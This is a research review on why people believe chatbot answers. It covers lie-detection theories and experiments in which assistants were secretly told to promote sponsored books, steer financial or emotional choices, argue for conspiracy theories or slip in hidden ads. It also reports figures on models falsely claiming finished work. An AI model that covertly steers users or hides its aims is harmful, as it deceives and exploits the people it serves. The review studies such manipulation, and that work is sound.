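Street (2015), in *ALIED*, rejects the idea of a default. He distinguishes information about the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail in it, from information about statements in general, such as "salespeople often lie to me". People use the particular information if it is reliable and otherwise fall back on what usually happens in that setting. Cues to lying are mostly weak and most people are usually honest, so the best guess is usually that the speaker is telling the truth. On this account, truth bias is an informed guess, and it should turn into a lie bias wherever people expect lies, as it does among police officers.

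Street describes ALIED in APS's *First Person* (APS is the Association for Psychological Science) as, in principle, an account of Bayesian updating. In that form, a listener who notices a cue works out:

odds of honesty = odds expected beforehand × (share of honest speakers who show the cue ÷ share of liars who show it)

One listener expects 60% of speakers to be honest, and another expects 40%. A cue that liars and honest speakers show equally often leaves them 20 points apart. If liars show the cue four times as often as honest speakers, a listener who sees it should lower the estimated chance that the speaker is honest, to about 27% for the first listener and about 14% for the second. Their expectations still affect their judgments, but the gap shrinks to 13 points.

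In *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015) tested whether people behave like this. They told 80 participants about a trivia game in which players could cheat. Every player had supposedly denied cheating in an interview, so the cheats were lying. Participants spent 160 practice trials learning how four behaviours, such as a higher-pitched voice or pauses in mid-sentence, related to honesty. The researchers invented the players, so they could set how often those showing each behaviour were honest, from 20% to 80% of the time. They then told half the participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, and the other half that it was so hard that most players must have cheated.

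When the cue was uninformative, participants who thought the game was easy judged 67% of the denials true, while those who thought it was hard judged 41% true. As the cues became more informative, in either direction, the difference between the groups shrank. This is good evidence that people can use a base rate (here, the share of players who were honest) and that they rely on it most when they have little other information. A modest difference in expectations was enough to produce this effect, as the first group thought that 44.5% of the players had cheated and the second group 58.5%.

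Street also cites research that is hard for Gilbert's theory to explain, in which people who expected falsehoods disbelieved as quickly and easily as others believed. He objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so a defender of truth-default theory can call anything that produces disbelief a trigger.

The trivia experiment is also limited, because participants knew they were judging lies and the researchers told them the base rate just before the test. Levine's claim is about people who aren't thinking about lies at all, and they may not think of base rates unprompted. Street reports that in experiments by Blair and colleagues, people made good use of background knowledge about a situation only when the researchers encouraged them to.

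*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* presents a more direct problem for ALIED. Across its three studies, with 679 participants in total, people's estimates of how many others lie did not predict how many statements they judged true. In the third study, participants judged court testimony and estimated how many witnesses lie in court, and even this more specific estimate did not predict their judgments. The researchers had chosen statements that were hard to judge either way, which is where, according to ALIED, expectations should matter most. They warn, however, that a single question may have measured those expectations poorly. The paper also describes Park and Levine's position, the nearest thing to a reply to Street, that the real share of lies has little effect on whether people believe a given message.

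Peebles and Street (2024) have since tried to make the account more exact. In *Combining individuating and context-general cues in lie detection*, they note that no theory had explained how memory produces a judgement of truth or lie, and they use ALIED as a basis for one.

### Epistemic vigilance

"Epistemic Vigilance", a 2010 article by Dan Sperber and colleagues, argues from evolution that people must have some way of filtering what they hear. If speakers could easily mislead listeners, listening would do more harm than good, and people would have stopped doing it. Sperber and colleagues proposed that people check whether the speaker is competent and well disposed towards them, and whether the content fits what they already believe. Most of this checking takes little effort. The article compares it to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide but still pay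 some attention to where others are going.

Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. He cites evidence such as the poor record of propaganda and election campaigns at changing minds. Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris found in 2005 that young children prefer to learn from a speaker who has been accurate before, which gives his view some support.

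Vigilance requires that people can understand a claim before they accept it, which Gilbert denies. *Believing What You're Told*, a study of politeness and inference, also treats understanding and assessment as separate parts of believing what others say, and recommends measuring them separately.

One objection is that people show little sign of this checking, since Clare's participants seldom mentioned honesty unprompted. A defender of vigilance can reply that the checks are unconscious until something fails them. That reply is reasonable, but it brings the theory close to Levine's, because a trigger can only work if some part of the listener's mind is already registering contradictions and motives.

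Researchers still disagree about how good this monitoring is. Participants almost never detect research confederates, which supports Levine, and the failures of propaganda support Mercier. These findings may well be compatible, because propaganda often contradicts what people already think, while a confederate says ordinary things that give nobody a reason to object. A chatbot's false answers are usually more like the confederate's statements, because they are plausible and the user has no strong view on the matter.

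### What each account predicts for a chatbot

None of these accounts began as a theory of machines, so their predictions for a conversational agent are extrapolations. The table compares what each account predicts if someone tells users that a chatbot is often wrong, tells them whose interests it serves, or distracts them while they read.

| Account | Users learn that it is often wrong | Users learn whose interests it serves | Users are distracted |
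|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | They still accept each answer at first, and can reject it given time | The same | They believe more false answers |
| ALIED | They believe all its answers less, unless the answers contain good cues | They believe it less if they now expect more falsehoods | They rely more on what they expected |
| Epistemic vigilance | They believe it less on topics where they doubt its competence | They doubt the claims that serve those interests | They check less well |
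| Truth-default theory | They become suspicious if the warning is strong enough | They become suspicious if the motive comes to mind | No clear prediction |

Gilbert's account therefore predicts that people initially believe a claim regardless of its source. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies this account to people looking up symptoms, who are often stressed or short of time and so may never question what they first accepted. ALIED predicts that belief depends on the error rate people expect. Epistemic vigilance predicts that it depends on the chatbot's competence and whether its interests match the user's.

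ALIED and epistemic vigilance also predict different effects from a general warning that a chatbot is often wrong. Such a warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so under ALIED it should mostly change users' response bias, making them doubt right and wrong answers alike. Under epistemic vigilance, the warning could help users tell right answers from wrong ones, provided they know enough about the topic for a false answer to seem odd.

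Gilbert and colleagues said it would count against their account if people who expect falsehoods mistook truths for falsehoods when interrupted, because that would suggest they can start from disbelief. A researcher could tell users that most of a chatbot's answers are wrong, interrupt them as they read, and test their memory of the answers later. Gilbert's account predicts that they will remember false answers as true, while ALIED suggests they will remember true answers as false. The test should include an "undecided" option, since leaving it out can bias responses towards belief.

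A researcher could test ALIED against vigilance using a shop's assistant that answers questions about both the shop's products and household tasks, such as removing a stain. Once users learn that the shop profits from its recommendations, vigilance predicts that they will doubt the recommendations but still believe the advice about stains. Under ALIED, if users come to expect more falsehoods in general, they would believe both less. Street could reply that people keep separate base rates for sales talk and household tips. That may be true, but if researchers can decide which statements share a base rate after seeing the result, ALIED becomes as hard to refute as a theory with an open list of triggers.

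Some evidence suggests that users respond to the content of a chatbot's advice. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice less weight when the accompanying explanation suggested it might be of lower quality. This fits vigilance, but it fits ALIED equally well, because the explanation is a cue about that particular piece of advice. However, explanations generally increased the weight participants gave the advice, and overall they weighted it more heavily than their own first estimates, whereas people in advice experiments more often favour their own judgement. The participants did respond to visible signs of weakness, but this is reassuring only if bad advice comes with such signs.

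### How often assistants are wrong

If people rely on an expected error rate, it matters whether that rate is close to the real one. Measurements of the real rate depend heavily on what counts as an error.

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Many of the problems concerned sources, and 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems. Two months earlier, when it released GPT-5, OpenAI had reported on a narrower problem, deception, which included claiming to have completed a task that the model had not completed. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, it classed 2.1% of the new model's reasoning responses as deceptive,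 down from 4.8% for its predecessor o3.

These figures are compatible, because recent news is hard for language models and missing sources are much more common than false reports of work done. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so neither figure is a good estimate for today's assistants. But the gap between them shows how wrong a user could be to assume that an assistant is as reliable on one kind of question as on another.

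Zhan and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users about deceptive answers they thought they had received. The survey can't supply an error rate, because everyone in it had already reported such answers. Besides oversimplified and outdated answers, 40% reported factual inaccuracies, 27% misleading implications and 16% fabricated stories. (The paper's summary gives 42% for outdated information, which looks like a slip, because the results count 104 users, or 47%.) Half had received deceptive answers while using ChatGPT for research, and 18% when asking about health.

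Among the users, 41% said this happened rarely, 52% sometimes and 7% very often. These are impressions of errors that people noticed, so they would not include an invented reference that nobody looked up. The users' expectations may therefore be too optimistic even if their memories are accurate. Only 9% said they always checked ChatGPT's answers, and 44% checked occasionally. After a deceptive answer, 54% kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

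It can be sensible to keep using a conversational AI that sometimes makes mistakes, if its answers are usually useful and the user can tolerate the errors. Checking every answer would use up much of the time the tool saves. The argument for believing people who are mostly honest also applies here, as long as the errors are rare and roughly random.

### Why a low error rate can leave people exposed

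Deception clusters on particular questions. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions for one user and gets about 1% of them wrong by accident. Ten of the questions are about what to buy, and on those a hidden instruction makes it mislead the user half the time. The user receives about ten accidental errors and five deceptions, so a user who believes every answer is right about 98.5% of the time overall but only about half the time on purchases.

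An average describes a question picked at random, but whoever wrote the hidden instruction picked the questions where a false belief would be profitable. Hundreds of sound answers about recipes and spelling then raise the user's confidence in the deceptive advice about purchases. Occasional checking wouldn't help much. If the user checked 50 of the 1,000 answers at random, the chance of including even one of the five deceptions would be less than one in four, and a deception that did turn up would look like another ordinary mistake.

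One piece of slanted advice about a loan or a medicine could harm a user more than the assistant has ever helped them. A person deciding how far to trust the assistant therefore needs to know how often it is wrong on questions where errors matter. Neither an audit of news answers nor a company's average over all conversations measures that.

Checking only the ten answers about purchases would cover all five deceptions with a hundredth of the effort of checking everything. To do that, the user would have to suspect that somebody had an interest in those answers, and neither a plausible answer nor a good record gives them reason to suspect it.

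## Whether people notice hidden aims in AI advice

Several experiments have tested whether people realize, without being told, that someone has an interest in an AI's answers. The participants knew they were talking with an AI, but not that the researchers had instructed it to steer them. The results cover three separate outcomes: whether people noticed the steering, whether it changed their choices or beliefs, and how they judged the assistant afterwards.

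### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

The fullest evidence on whether people notice hidden aims comes from a shopping task. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored.

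In the first of two experiments, some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others chatted with one of two assistants. One showed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally, and the other was told to persuade participants to choose a sponsored book. The assistants ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The second experiment, a few weeks later, tested two variations of the persuasive assistant. Some participants were warned that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. Others used an assistant told to promote the books too subtly for anyone to notice.

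| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with persuasion and instructions to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The search page and the neutral chat gave similar results, so chatting by itself made little difference. Telling the models to persuade had a large effect with all five.

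The assistants seldom needed to lie. Demonstrably false claims in a book's favour were only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of the others, while plausible praise that couldn't be checked against the catalogue was 43 points more common. The assistants also wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book, and tended to describe the other books flatly or attach warnings to them. Playing down the alternatives in these ways predicted people's choices better than praise did, but this link may not be causal, because the models chose their own tactics. Fact-checking would have caught very little of the bias, which was mostly in what the assistants emphasised.

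### How many people noticed

The detection score combines two steps. Participants first said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion, and anyone who said no scored zero. The others named the products they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those products that were sponsored. Most participants reported no bias and so scored zero. With the persuasive assistant, 22.3% reported bias, and 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. With the concealed version, the figures were 14.6% and 68.0%.

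These are hit rates. The false-alarm rate has to come from the neutral chat, the closest thing to an honest assistant in the experiment. The neutral chat's detection score was 3.6%, and the people who reported bias in it were 37.6% accurate. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that about 10% of participants reported bias. Using these rates, d′ (discernment) is about 0.54 for the persuasive assistant and 0.25 for the concealed one, and c (response bias) is about +1.03 and +1.18, respectively.

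The average lie-detection judge in Bond and DePaulo has a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about +0.18. So the shoppers told a steering assistant from a neutral one at least as well as people usually tell lies from truths, but they were far more reluctant to say that anything was wrong. The comparison is rough. The neutral assistant put sponsored books first, so some shoppers who reported bias there were right. Lie-detection participants also judge every message, whereas the shoppers gave one answer about the whole session. Still, a c above 1 is a very strong tendency to report nothing, and it accounts for most of the low detection.

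The estimated 10% also changes how to interpret the concealment result. Salvi and colleagues consider a covert assistant the most worrying case because it still influences people while few notice. But concealment also made the assistant much less persuasive. Compared with the neutral chat, unconcealed persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, and concealed persuasion raised it by 14. The share who reported bias rose by about 13 and 5 points, respectively. Concealment therefore reduced both effects by around 60%. This is somewhat reassuring, although a company that cared more about avoiding complaints than about sales might still choose concealment.

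### When participants knew about the promotion

The warning and labels are a form of intent disclosure, which means telling people what the AI has been instructed to achieve. They roughly doubled the detection score, but compliance fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. That difference was not statistically reliable, and the standard errors are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 12 points. The two groups took part in different experiments a few weeks apart, so the comparison is slightly weaker than one between groups recruited together.

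A detection score of 35.1% seems very low for people who had read a warning and could see the labels, but the wording of the question may explain part of it. Someone who saw a book marked "Sponsored" could reasonably say that the assistant wasn't biased, because it had disclosed the promotion. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that participants noticed the label but didn't connect it to how the assistant was arguing. The assistants used almost the same tactics with the label as without it, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

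Following the advice may also have been reasonable. The search tool returned the five books that best matched a request, and one of them was randomly chosen as the sponsored book. The sponsored book was therefore about as likely as any other to suit the reader. People lost little by accepting it, and had no particular reason to refuse it even if they knew it was sponsored.

### Hidden aims that work against the user

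Other experiments gave the AI aims that were bad for the user. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants and asked them to make financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. One assistant tried to benefit the user, another had a hidden objective, and the third had a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. Participants rated the options, which showed whether they came to prefer the one the assistant was secretly promoting over the best one.

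In the financial decisions, the odds of preferring the promoted option were 5.24 times as high when the assistant had a hidden objective as when it was neutral, and 7.96 times as high when it also had the list of tactics. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 5.52 and 5.71. Odds ratios make differences look larger than percentages do. If a fifth of the neutral group had preferred the promoted option, an odds ratio of 5.24 would mean that about 57% of the hidden-objective group did, which is still a large effect. The tactics made no clear difference overall, so someone who wants to steer users may only need to give a model the aim. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and nobody lost money by following bad advice.

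An experiment on investment choices by Joshua Greubel, Henrik Guhling and Fabian Herweg suggests the same. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), biased AI recommendations discouraged some people from choosing the best option, even though they would have made excellent decisions on their own. Herweg concludes that disclosing the use of AI is not enough, and that what matters is the system's objectives and the economic interests behind it.

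The effects are smaller when researchers measure beliefs about everyday problems. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each chose a question about their career, money, privacy, health or relationships. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, and rated the statement again. In four of the six groups, the model had a hidden incentive. Some incentives were harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot or encouraging unnecessary spending, while their "prosocial" counterparts encouraged outside support or cheaper alternatives. In half the groups, the model also had a profile of the user.

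Beliefs shifted an average of 5.8 points in the intended direction across the four groups with a hidden incentive, compared with 1.4 points in the two control groups. Harmful incentives moved beliefs by about 10 points, while prosocial ones did not reliably move them. Personal profiles made no reliable difference for either type of incentive.

This doesn't show that bad advice is naturally more persuasive than good advice. Shen and colleagues suggest that people may already agree that they should rest more or compare prices, which leaves them little room to move. A fairer test would compare people who began equally far from the position the model was promoting. The average shift was also modest compared with the differences between individuals, whose shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Their smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced shifts of similar overall size,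 but that figure includes changes in either direction and in the control groups, so it is weak evidence that the hidden incentives worked as well.

### Arguing for a false claim as well as a true one

In the experiments on shopping and everyday advice, people might have found the assistant's suggestions acceptable. That explanation works less well when people come to believe a false claim. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Participants didn't know which instruction it had received.

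The first experiment used a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size between these changes could easily be due to chance. Results were similar for the standard version, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. On average, the model was about as persuasive whether or not its conclusion was well supported. But very large changes were more often toward disbelief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it.

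This design includes both a deceptive and a mostly truthful persuader, so it can test whether people tell them apart. An automated fact-check found that the model's claims were less accurate when it argued for conspiracy theories. Yet participants rated its bias almost the same in both cases, at 0.14 and 0.19 on a scale from −2 to 2.

However, bias is different from dishonesty. The model that argued against a theory was also one-sided, so a careful participant could have rated both models as equally biased while trusting one much more. More worryingly, participants judged the case for the conspiracy theories stronger than the case against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said it contained more information they hadn't heard before. Since everyone had chosen a theory they found partly credible, the model that supported it may have seemed to confirm their suspicions.

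The beliefs were reversible. After telling participants that the AI had misled them, Costello and colleagues had it correct its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to about six points below where it had started. Participants had not reliably rejected inaccurate arguments on their own, but GPT-4o was much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories in the third experiment, when it was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

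### Seeing the brand and missing the advertisement

A person can notice what an assistant is promoting without realising that it is a promotion. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that guessed users' interests from their messages and worked suitable products into its answers. They told 179 American participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. The participants used it for tasks such as writing a story or planning meals, and then for anything they liked. One group's chatbot had no advertisements, another's had unmarked advertisements, and a third's showed a small "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained an advertisement. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

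Products appeared nearly eight times in an average conversation, and between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands. Fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". Another had noticed Marvel in a story but thought it was relevant, and a third participant said LinkedIn Learning was a trustworthy brand that raised no concerns. About half of the participants shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four people clicked on it.

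Some participants did recognise the advertisements at once. One explained that most language models don't do this, so the participant was comparing the chatbot with others. That clue will disappear if advertising inside answers becomes normal. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was putting advertisements in ChatGPT but had said they would not alter its replies. The experimental chatbot, by contrast, put advertisements in the replies themselves.

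Participants asked the chatbot why it was showing advertisements, or told it to stop, more often than they clicked the link that explained the advertisements. Asking is natural in a conversation, but it relies on the chatbot to describe its own advertising honestly.

### How people judge the assistant afterwards

People often prefer an assistant with a hidden aim when they don't know about the aim. Tang and colleagues found that participants rated GPT-4o with unmarked advertisements as more credible, helpful and convincing than the version without any, although an automated comparison had rated the answers with advertisements as worse. Each combination of model and advertising had only about 30 participants, so the ratings need repeating with more people. But they agree with other evidence that an unnoticed deception can leave people more trusting afterwards. In a study by Costello and colleagues,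 trust in generative AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 points after it argued against one.

Learning about the aim changes these judgements more than it changes decisions. After Tang and colleagues raised the subject of advertising, many participants called it manipulative and intrusive. Salvi and colleagues also tested whether disclosure changed what people did, by offering everyone a choice between the book and an extra dollar before and after revealing which books were sponsored. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in the neutral chat group, and by a statistically unreliable 1.2 points in the search page group.

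Salvi and colleagues describe the declines as modest and conclude that the assistants had created genuine conviction. But only 30% to 39% of participants had kept their book in the first place, so a fall of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds, a noticeable reaction to news about a book they had just chosen. A sponsored book was also no worse a match than the others, so people could keep it because they liked it, however they had come to choose it.

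In the month-long study *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat with a companion called Day, without at first telling them that it had a goal for each conversation. Participants noticed some of its behaviour. Some felt pushed when it kept pressing for more about their feelings, and it seemed to be taking over when it abruptly changed the subject. In interviews afterwards, the researchers showed them Day's goals and instructions, which left some feeling empowered and others disenchanted. The study had few participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common either reaction is, but it suggests that people can sense pressure in a conversation well before they know its purpose.

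### Whether low detection shows a truth-default

Truth-default theory suggests that people didn't look for a hidden aim because the possibility rarely occurred to them. But the same results could occur if the steering was too subtle to see, or if people didn't care enough to look. Compliance can't show which explanation is right, because people may follow an assistant even when they are aware of its aim. More than half of the participants who had read a warning and seen labels still chose a sponsored book.

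The detection figures are better evidence, but they come from a direct question about bias. A participant who answered "no" may never have considered bias, or may have wondered about the assistant's enthusiasm and decided it was normal. Only a participant who had never considered it was in the truth-default state. Levine's thought-listing method could help tell the two apart. Tang and colleagues came closest to this method because they asked about brands before mentioning advertising. The participants who took the brands for ordinary suggestions had seen the relevant evidence and interpreted it innocently, as the theory would predict.

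Shen and colleagues asked trained annotators to read some of the conversations and rate how strongly the AI pursued a hidden incentive. The average rating was 4.54 out of 5 for conversations in which the AI had one and 1.42 for the controls, and the annotators almost never confused the two. They rated only a small sample and, unlike the participants, were looking for hidden incentives. Still, the steering in that experiment was visible in the text to a reader with a reason to look.

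The same may not be true of the book assistant. Participants who reported bias mostly named the right products, which suggests that there were clues to find, but they may have happened to see the most blatant sales pitches. The clues also had an innocent explanation. A good bookseller talks longest about the book that seems to suit the customer, so 67 extra words of enthusiasm are weak evidence of bias. People noticed less when the assistant promoted its books more subtly, as we would expect if detection depends partly on the strength of the clues and not only on whether people become suspicious.

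Low stakes are harder to rule out as an explanation. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet more than six in ten participants preferred a dollar to the one they had picked, so they had little reason to examine the advice closely. If Clare is right about the effect of a personal stake, people might be much more suspicious of the same assistant when it recommends a mortgage. But people often ask for mortgage advice because they don't understand mortgages, and caring about the answer wouldn't give them the knowledge to see what was wrong with it.

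The most likely explanation is that people seldom considered a hidden aim and that the clues were seldom strong enough to make them consider one. The evidence that people seldom considered one is strongest in the experiments on everyday advice and advertising, where annotators or the participants themselves could see what was happening. For the concealed book assistant, subtlety may explain as much as any truth-default.

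### What a human adviser would add

None of this shows that people are less suspicious of a machine than of a person. Salvi and colleagues compared their assistants with a search page with no persuasive text, rather than with a human adviser. A person who promoted the same books just as subtly might have gone equally unnoticed. If so, the low detection rate would reflect how people treat advice in general, as truth-default theory says, rather than a particular weakness in how they deal with AI.

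A useful experiment would have four groups. Participants would get advice from a person or an AI, and each adviser would either promote certain books or recommend whatever suited the customer. The steering would have to be equally obvious in both cases, which researchers could check by having readers who don't know the source rate the transcripts. The two neutral groups are essential because people may suspect any human salesperson of earning a commission, even one who isn't steering them.

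People might report bias more often in a steering human than in a steering AI only because they are readier to suspect humans. Suppose 40% of participants noticed bias in the steering human, compared with 22% for the steering AI. If 22% also reported bias in the neutral human, d′ would be about 0.52, nearly the same as the 0.54 estimated for the persuasive book assistant, which would mean people detect bias about equally well in both.

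The experiment would not show why people treated the two advisers differently. Human advisers might reveal their aims through awkward phrasing or visible eagerness, or people might think of a commission more readily when the adviser is a person. To isolate the effect of who people believe is advising them, researchers could give all participants the same messages, telling some that a person wrote them and others that an AI did. Also including real human advisers would show how much the advisers' own behaviour adds.

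## Whether people learn to distrust an AI that is often wrong

Most participants in the experiments on hidden aims had only one conversation with an assistant, so they had no chance to learn from its mistakes. Ordinary users go back to the same assistant for months. If it keeps giving them bad advice, they might stop trusting it without knowing why the advice was bad. ALIED and epistemic vigilance both predict this loss of trust, if people find out about the errors.

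In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in four preregistered experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated how sure they were. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that is speeding up. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it.

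In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, which tested how persuasive it still was. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, while others got no feedback. The instructions said that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that it was an AI or had an answer to defend. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

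### What feedback changed

The table shows how many participants agreed with the AI after the last conversation and how sure they had been of their own answer beforehand.

| Experiment | Feedback | Average confidence beforehand | AI had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
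| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

People followed an accurate adviser more than an inaccurate one when they received feedback, but without feedback the adviser's record made no reliable difference. In the second experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant was very unsure about, so changing the answer was easy. They also took place at different times, with different students. The third experiment dealt with both problems by ending with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and by assigning feedback at random. On that final question, the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the AI that had been consistently wrong earlier still persuaded 48% of participants, compared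 with 38% for the one that had been accurate. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Feedback on the AI's answers protected people from an AI that was often wrong, but not from a reliable one. Among people who had seen the AI proved right four times, two thirds let it persuade them to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An assistant that people trust because it has been accurate is therefore in a strong position to mislead them once, on a question that matters.

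Participants had no financial reason to answer correctly, which may have made them less careful. But payment might not change much. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which payment raised the accuracy of people with access to AI from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% for people without it.

### Trust starts high

Most people relied on the AI adviser straight away, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it had proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, with American adults recruited online, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with in the first conversation. In the first experiment, the share of participants persuaded by a consistently wrong AI when it disagreed with them fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, as participants saw the correct answers.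 The second experiment, without feedback, found no systematic change.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an AI and lose it, rather than gain it. The high initial trust is well supported, but a good record also seems to increase trust. In the third experiment, the accurate AI persuaded 67% of people who had seen its answers confirmed and 38% of those who hadn't. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

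The fourth experiment's results are less clear. After a perfect record, GPT-5's success rate rose from 83% to 90%, which was not a statistically reliable change. But GPT-5 had argued for the truth in most of the early conversations and only about half of the final ones, which made the final ones harder. In a fairer comparison that the researchers hadn't planned, the rate rose from 74% to 90%. This increase was statistically reliable, though a further analysis left it in doubt.

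People's opinions of the adviser changed more than their behaviour did. In the first experiment, participants rated the consistently wrong AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability on average, but 61% of them still followed it. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people estimated that the wrong AI made incorrect statements more often than the accurate one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally.

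People also did not work out why the AI was wrong. After seeing its errors in the first experiment, they thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). People can therefore learn from feedback that an AI's advice is bad without learning that it has a hidden objective. A shopper who blames bad recommendations on the assistant's ignorance might tell it more about what they want, which would help it steer them.

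### Bare hints and human advisers

An adviser can persuade people through its arguments or its reputation. To separate the two, Jones and colleagues gave about half the participants in the third experiment a hint instead of a conversation. The hint stated the supposedly correct answer without giving reasons. On the last question, 17% of people followed the hint, while 42% followed the AI after a conversation.

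Feedback had a similar effect on whether people followed hints. When participants saw the correct answers, 25% followed hints from a source that had always been right and 6% followed hints from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People may therefore judge an AI by its record, as they would a barometer or any other indicator, and be further swayed by its arguments. Jones and colleagues found little evidence that conversation builds a special kind of trust, although an adviser's record had a slightly larger effect in conversations than in hints on a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence.

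The fourth experiment also used human advisers, who were other participants told to argue for an assigned answer. Across all conversations, including those in which the participant already agreed with the adviser, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83% and 50%. A perfect record also helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers. On the last question, people followed the human adviser 51% of the time if the adviser had always been right and 45% of the time if the adviser had been right on half the questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

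This study compared GPT-5 with amateurs. The human advisers often knew no more about physics than the people they were advising, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One told a participant that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A good record may do little to make people trust an adviser whose explanations sound wrong. A physicist might have done much better, so the result doesn't show that people trust machines more than human experts. It also doesn't show that the word "AI" made people more trusting, because nobody told participants whether their adviser was human or AI.

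### When the truth had an advantage

Even without knowing an adviser's record, people could protect themselves if false arguments were less convincing than true ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations, leaving out those in which the adviser's record could have affected the result. When the AI disagreed with participants, it persuaded 81% of them if it argued for the truth and 71% if it argued for a falsehood.

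This advantage grew with people's initial confidence in their own answer, from about one percentage point for those who were 50% sure to about 17 points for those who were 90% sure. Nearly all of it came from people who were both right and confident, because people who were right became harder to persuade as their confidence rose. But participants were at least 90% sure of only about a fifth of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

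The advantage also depended on having a conversation. In the early rounds of the third experiment, among people who got no feedback, the AI persuaded 81% when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. For bare hints the figures were 25% and 32%, so there was no advantage for the truth. Explaining an answer apparently gives the other person a chance to notice if it doesn't make sense.

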